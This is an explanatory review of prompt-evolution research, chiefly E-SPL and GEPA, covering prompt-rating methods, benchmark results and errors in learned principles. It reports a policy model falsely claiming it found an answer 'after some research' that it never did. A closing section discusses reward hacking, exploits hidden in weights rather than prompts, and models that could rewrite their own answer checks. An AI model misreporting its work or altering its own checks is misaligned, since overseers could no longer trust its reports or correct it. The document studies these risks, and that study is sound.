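Prompt evolution can add little when a model already does well. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), GEPA found no improvement on AMC, another mathematics competition, where the starting prompt already scored close to the maximum. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant accuracy gain from structured prompt search on frontier reasoning models, even on 190 hard problems with room for improvement. If a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem, better instructions won't help unless they include that knowledge.

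### Prompts that serve a faulty score

Improving the prompt doesn't fix a faulty score. Most of the tasks above have known answers or constraints that a program can check, so the results are weak evidence for or against reward hacking.

One experiment in the original paper shows how readily the search follows a bad objective. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that GEPA looked for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 without contradicting the task. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The resulting prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction about where to put the final answer. The model then ended most of its responses by copying the placeholder from that instruction instead of giving a number. Anyone can read a prompt, unlike trained weights, but few people would have guessed this one's effect without running it.

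## Evolving system prompts while the weights are trained (E-SPL)

Evolutionary System Prompt Learning (E-SPL) evolves the policy's system prompt, as GEPA does, and trains the policy's weights in the same run. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) tests several system prompts on the same problems at every training step. The rollouts update the policy's weights, and their scores rank the prompts. The criterion for success stays fixed throughout training, since the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

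### One training step

Each step in the experiments uses ten problems and three system prompts. The policy attempts every problem five times under each prompt, and reinforcement learning uses the resulting 150 rollouts to update a small set of added weights. The paper gives a group size of five per problem and system prompt, which implies that the algorithm compares a rollout only with others for the same problem and prompt, so a rollout gains no advantage just from having better instructions.

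E-SPL starts with a single prompt and builds a population from it. A prompt's score for a step is the share of its 50 attempts that succeeded. E-SPL edits the prompt with the highest score and adds the edited version to the population. It reuses the training rollouts, so unlike GEPA it needs no separate validation rollouts. The editing makes each step about 20% longer, mostly because the next step can't start until the editing is finished.

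Prompt updates and weight updates affect each other. *COEVO* (2026), a later method that alternates between periods of weight training and prompt updates, describes how a new prompt changes which rollouts the policy learns from, and how new weights change the policy's response to the same prompt.

### Ranking prompts while the policy changes

Success rates from different steps aren't comparable, because both the problems and the weights have changed. Suppose the model solves 40% of its problems with one prompt at step 5 and 60% with another at step 50. The second prompt may be better, but its problems may also have been easier, and the model had trained for 45 more steps. Choosing by raw score would tend to favour the most recently used prompts. Within a single step, E-SPL tests all three prompts on the same problems with the same weights, so it keeps only their ranking within each step.

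A ranking leaves out the margin, so a prompt that wins by one success in 50 attempts gets as much credit as one that wins by 20. The order is also noisy. When prompts succeed on about half their attempts, one whose true success rate is three percentage points higher than a rival's will finish ahead only about 58% of the time. E-SPL therefore combines the rankings from many steps using TrueSkill, a system developed to rate online game players.

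TrueSkill gives each prompt an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, which start at 25 and about 8.3. When prompt i beats prompt j, the estimates change as follows:

$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\,v,\qquad \mu_j\leftarrow\mu_j-\frac{\sigma_j^2}{c}\,v,\qquad c^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+2\beta^2$$

Here β, about 4.2, allows for luck in a single result, and v is larger when the win is more surprising. The update also reduces both uncertainties. With three prompts, TrueSkill treats the ranking as two such comparisons, first against second and second against third, and adjusts the ratings until they fit both.

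E-SPL chooses prompts for the next step using a selection score of μ + 2σ, which is a prompt's rating plus twice the uncertainty in that rating. This favours prompts that have had few trials. For example, a prompt rated 27 with an uncertainty of 2 scores 31, while one rated 25 with an uncertainty of 6 scores 37. In the simplified rule that the researchers recommend, the prompt with the highest score always gets one of the three places, and E-SPL fills the other two at random from the ten newest prompts.

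If these two prompts met without a third, the default settings would give these results, rounded to one decimal:

| Result | Well-tested prompt | Selection score | Less-tested prompt | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the comparison | 27.0 ± 2.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 ± 6.0 | 37.0 |
| Less-tested prompt wins | 26.5 ± 2.0 | 30.5 | 29.2 ± 4.9 | 39.0 |
| Well-tested prompt wins | 27.3 ± 2.0 | 31.3 | 22.1 ± 5.1 | 32.2 |

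A single result moves the uncertain rating by three or four points and the established rating by less than half a point. Even after a loss, the less-tested prompt keeps a slightly higher selection score.

Each step tests three prompts and creates about 1.2 new ones, so a prompt takes part in only about 2.5 rankings on average before newer ones replace it. Much of its rating therefore comes from its parent. The ratings still seem informative, since Zhang and colleagues report that the ratings predicted the relative performance of prompts on the test problems.

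A rating can also go out of date as the weights change. TrueSkill allows for this by raising σ slightly before each update, but the default increase is so small that a σ of 2 would grow to only about 2.2 over 100 updates if nothing else changed it. Restricting selection to the ten newest prompts probably does more to remove prompts that suited an earlier policy.

### How the winning prompt changes

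A separate reference model with fixed weights edits the prompt. For mutation, it uses only problems that the policy sometimes solved and sometimes failed under the winning prompt, so that it can compare successes with failures under the same instructions. It first summarises each rollout, noting which principles from the prompt the policy used and where the attempt went wrong. It then compares the summaries, given the correct answer, and proposes at most two edits per problem. Finally, it combines the proposals from all the problems into one revision, merging overlapping principles. It is instructed to write short, general principles of no more than 32 words.

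Small edits preserve principles that already work and avoid abrupt changes in the instructions the policy is learning under. The new prompt inherits its parent's estimated skill, with the uncertainty raised from σ to √(σ² + 1). A child of the well-tested prompt above would start with an estimated skill of 27 and an uncertainty of 2.2, which gives it a slightly higher selection score than its parent.

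In about one step in five, E-SPL also performs crossover. It lists the problems on which each of the three prompts did best and has the reference model identify the principles that explain those wins. The model then adds the useful principles to the prompt that did best overall. With only five attempts per problem, a prompt can easily win by luck, so the model must also check whether the principles account for each win.

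E-SPL gives a crossover prompt a questionable starting rating. It averages the parents' ratings, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones, and calculates the uncertainty as if the parents were independent measurements of one skill. With the two example prompts as parents, the child would start at 26.8 with an uncertainty of 1.9, which is lower than either parent's even though the child has never had a trial. Its selection score of 30.6 would also be lower than both of theirs. This could be one reason crossover made little difference in the experiments. Adding it raised the result on one mathematics test from 51.6% to 52.7% and lowered another from 45.1% to 44.5%.

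### Results against training or evolution alone

The mathematics experiments used the open model DeepSeek-v3.1. The tests were AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another competition for high-school students) and BeyondAIME, a harder set on which the researchers tested a policy trained on easier AIME problems. In the search experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b answered questions with a Wikipedia search tool. "Evolution only" uses E-SPL's prompt search with the weights frozen, and the table shows success rates in percent:

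| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.6 | 39.3 | 36.5 | not given |
| Evolution only | 57.3 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, equal rollouts | not given | 50.5 | 39.2 | not given |
| Evolution, then reinforcement learning | 58.1 | not given | not given | not given |
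| E-SPL | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 48.6 |

E-SPL came first on all four tests, but it used 15 rollouts per problem while ordinary GRPO used five. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO again with 15 rollouts. Its scores on HMMT and BeyondAIME rose by only 0.5 and 0.4 points, and E-SPL still led by 2.2 and 5.9 points, so the extra rollouts don't explain its advantage. This comparison doesn't count the computation that the reference model uses to edit the system prompts.

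The researchers also report that E-SPL reached GRPO's final score on HMMT in 2.1 times fewer passes through the training data. But each pass used three times as many rollouts, so E-SPL needed about 1.4 times as many rollouts in total. When GRPO used the same number of rollouts per pass, E-SPL needed 1.8 times fewer passes on HMMT and 2.6 times fewer on BeyondAIME, and therefore fewer rollouts in total.

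The test sets are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain of 4.3 points over reinforcement learning amounts to 1.3 problems. The search test has 64 questions, and the gain there is just under three questions. Averaging several attempts per problem makes the scores steadier, but a different set of 30 problems could still change which method scores higher. The smallest gain is 2.7 points, on HMMT, and it falls to 1.6 if E-SPL uses mutation without crossover. The 52.7% for HMMT comes from the version with crossover and the 45.1% for BeyondAIME from the version without it, so each figure in the table is the better of two results.

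The BeyondAIME result is the most convincing. The test has 100 problems and is the only one on which the researchers repeated E-SPL with different random seeds. Three runs averaged 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. They ran the baselines only once, but GRPO with equal rollouts scored more than five points lower, and its scores would have to vary far more than E-SPL's did to close that gap.

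### Joint training and its alternatives

E-SPL outperforms both prompt evolution alone and reinforcement learning alone, which shows that combining them helps, but not that they have to run together. Zhang and colleagues also tried them in sequence on AIME 2025. They evolved a prompt in one pass, then trained the weights under it with reinforcement learning, and reached 58.1%. Joint training scored 2.5 points higher, a difference of less than one problem in 30. They attribute this to the editor always working from the current policy's latest failures. They also note that the two approaches are hard to compare at equal computation, because evolving a prompt separately takes many rollouts of its own.

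Joint training has a similarly small lead in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, which suggests the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report no sequential run for BeyondAIME, where E-SPL gained most over reinforcement learning alone. They also report no run that trains fresh weights under E-SPL's final prompt, a control also missing for Meta Policy Optimization.

Zhang and colleagues call weight training and prompt evolution "deeply synergistic". If that means that the combination gains more than the two methods gain separately, it is true of only one of the three mathematics tests. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model in percentage points:

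| Test | Evolution only | Reinforcement learning only | Sum of the two | E-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 13.4 |
| BeyondAIME | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

On AIME and HMMT, E-SPL gained clearly less than the sum. Further improvement may be harder at higher scores, but the prompt and the weights likely also encode some of the same things.

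Zhang and colleagues also tried having the policy edit the prompts with its current weights, but this consistently did worse than using the frozen reference model. They attribute this to the instability of an editor that keeps changing, and note that the policy is trained to solve problems, not to reflect on mistakes. Guan and colleagues likewise used a frozen model to check new criteria in EvoRubric. A frozen editor never improves, however, so its ability limits the quality of the prompts, and the method may not work with weaker models. One solution might be to train the editor too, rewarding it when a new prompt gets a higher rating than its parent, but Zhang and colleagues leave open how to avoid the same instability.

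### Knowledge in the prompt and skill in the weights

The researchers suggest that E-SPL divides what the model learns between prompts and weights. Prompts would hold declarative knowledge, meaning facts and strategies that can be put into words, and weights would hold procedural knowledge, meaning skills that come from practice. The printed mathematics prompts are consistent with the suggestion about declarative knowledge. They contain between 12 and 36 numbered principles, such as when to use the Chinese remainder theorem, and reminders to test small cases.

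The search prompt is less obviously declarative. The original told the policy to think, search and try new queries until it had enough information. The evolved version is a strict sequence of steps: predict the exact wording of the answer, search for it in quotation marks, label each result as verified or not, and give an answer of one to five words. This is a procedure in the ordinary sense, and it counts as declarative only because the researchers use that term for anything that can be put into words. By that definition, every prompt contains only declarative knowledge.

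Their definition of procedural knowledge is just as broad. Suppose training changes the weights from θ to θ′ under the prompt s_old, and evolution then looks for a new prompt s_new that has the same effect on the old weights. They identify procedural knowledge with the difference that remains:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\theta,s_{\text{new}})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\theta',s_{\text{old}})\big)>0$$

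D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A positive value shows only that no prompt exactly reproduces the trained policy's behaviour. The value would also be positive if training had stored a fact in the weights or merely made the answers longer.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the division reflects their intuition and the patterns they noticed, and that they did not measure it. A simple experiment could test part of it by scoring the original and the trained weights, each with the original and the evolved prompt. Zhang and colleagues write that the trained model depends on the evolved prompts for its best performance, but they do not report this comparison. The overlap in gains on AIME and HMMT is some evidence against a clean division.

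The printed answers show the policy using the prompt at least some of the time, though citing a principle does not always help it solve the problem. On one BeyondAIME problem, it first settled on 2, then cited the principle about testing small cases, worked through two of them and reached the correct answer, 432. On a geometry problem, it cited a principle about the order of labels on a polygon, got stuck, and wrote that it had found the answer 6 "after some research". It had done no research, and the correct answer is 8.5.

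### Mistakes that a reader can find

Zhang and colleagues found two subtle errors in the learned principles. One principle gives a formula for the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product. For (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), where n is any whole number, the formula gives 12. The correct answer is 24, because any four consecutive numbers include two even numbers, one of which is divisible by 4. The formula counts only one factor of 2 from each even number.

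The other principle, for connecting points in pairs with the shortest total length, is to pair them "along efficient paths". A policy could apply this by joining the nearest points first. With points at 0, 10, 19 and 29 on a line, that joins 10 to 19 and then 0 to 29, for a total of 38. Joining 0 to 10 and 19 to 29 gives a total of 20.

Both errors are still in the final prompt for HMMT. Selection puts little pressure on prompts to lose them, because a rule that usually helps can raise a prompt's success rate even if it is sometimes wrong, and a rule that rarely applies hardly affects the rate. Some principles are also very narrow, although the instructions call for general ones. One in the BeyondAIME prompt concerns primes of the form a² + b² and two specific expressions in a and b, and probably came from a single training problem.

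The evolved search prompt has different weaknesses. It allows at most two different queries, which is too few for a question that needs three facts in sequence. It also treats any .org website as reliable. This rule probably did no harm in the experiment, where the tool searched Wikipedia, but it could mislead a policy that searched the whole web.

The researchers see the readability of these errors as an advantage over changes to weights, because people can find and correct a faulty line. According to the project's web page, *system prompt learning*, further verification or formal methods could also correct them. Zhang and colleagues wrote corrected versions of both mathematical principles, but they report no test of whether the corrections improved the policy's answers. Finding the mistakes took expertise, and the explanations of them run to several pages. They say the main bottleneck in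 their experiments was usually wrong conclusions by the reference model, rather than a lack of variety among the prompts. Later rounds of editing or human oversight had to correct those conclusions.

### Reward hacking and the safety of self-rewriting

The rewards in these experiments come from fixed checks of the final answer, and the tests measure the same thing on new problems. As with GEPA, the gains are therefore not evidence that evolving the system prompt reduces reward hacking.

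Readable prompts could still make exploits of a faulty reward easier to notice. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on tasks whose reward functions had loopholes and found that the resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those descriptions improved the model's behaviour. Their post, *prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, explains that exploits should be visible when only the prompt changes, because the prompt has to contain any strategy the search discovers.

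That reasoning doesn't carry over to E-SPL, because its weights change too. A policy could learn an exploit through its weights without any line in the prompt mentioning it. Or the prompt could describe the exploit, and the policy could keep using it after someone deleted the line, because many steps of training had reinforced it in the weights. Comparing the policy's behaviour before and after the deletion would reveal this, but Biddulph and Carroll's experiments did not train weights, and Zhang and colleagues did not use a reward with loopholes. Even a prompt that contains the whole strategy can be hard to interpret, as GEPA's adversarial prompt about honey and sleeping dolphins showed.

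Zhang and colleagues say that the safety of systems that rewrite their own instructions remains an important open question. E-SPL can change only the prompts and the policy's weights. *COEVO* has similar limits, since its objective, evaluator and training algorithm are fixed. It describes itself as a bounded form of recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its own improvements to improve further. *WHALE* (2026) jointly optimises the weights and the harness, the program that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The E-SPL project page describes a much more distant prospect, models that modify their own training scripts. A model that could do this could also change the answer checks, the one part of E-SPL that neither the policy nor the editor can change.
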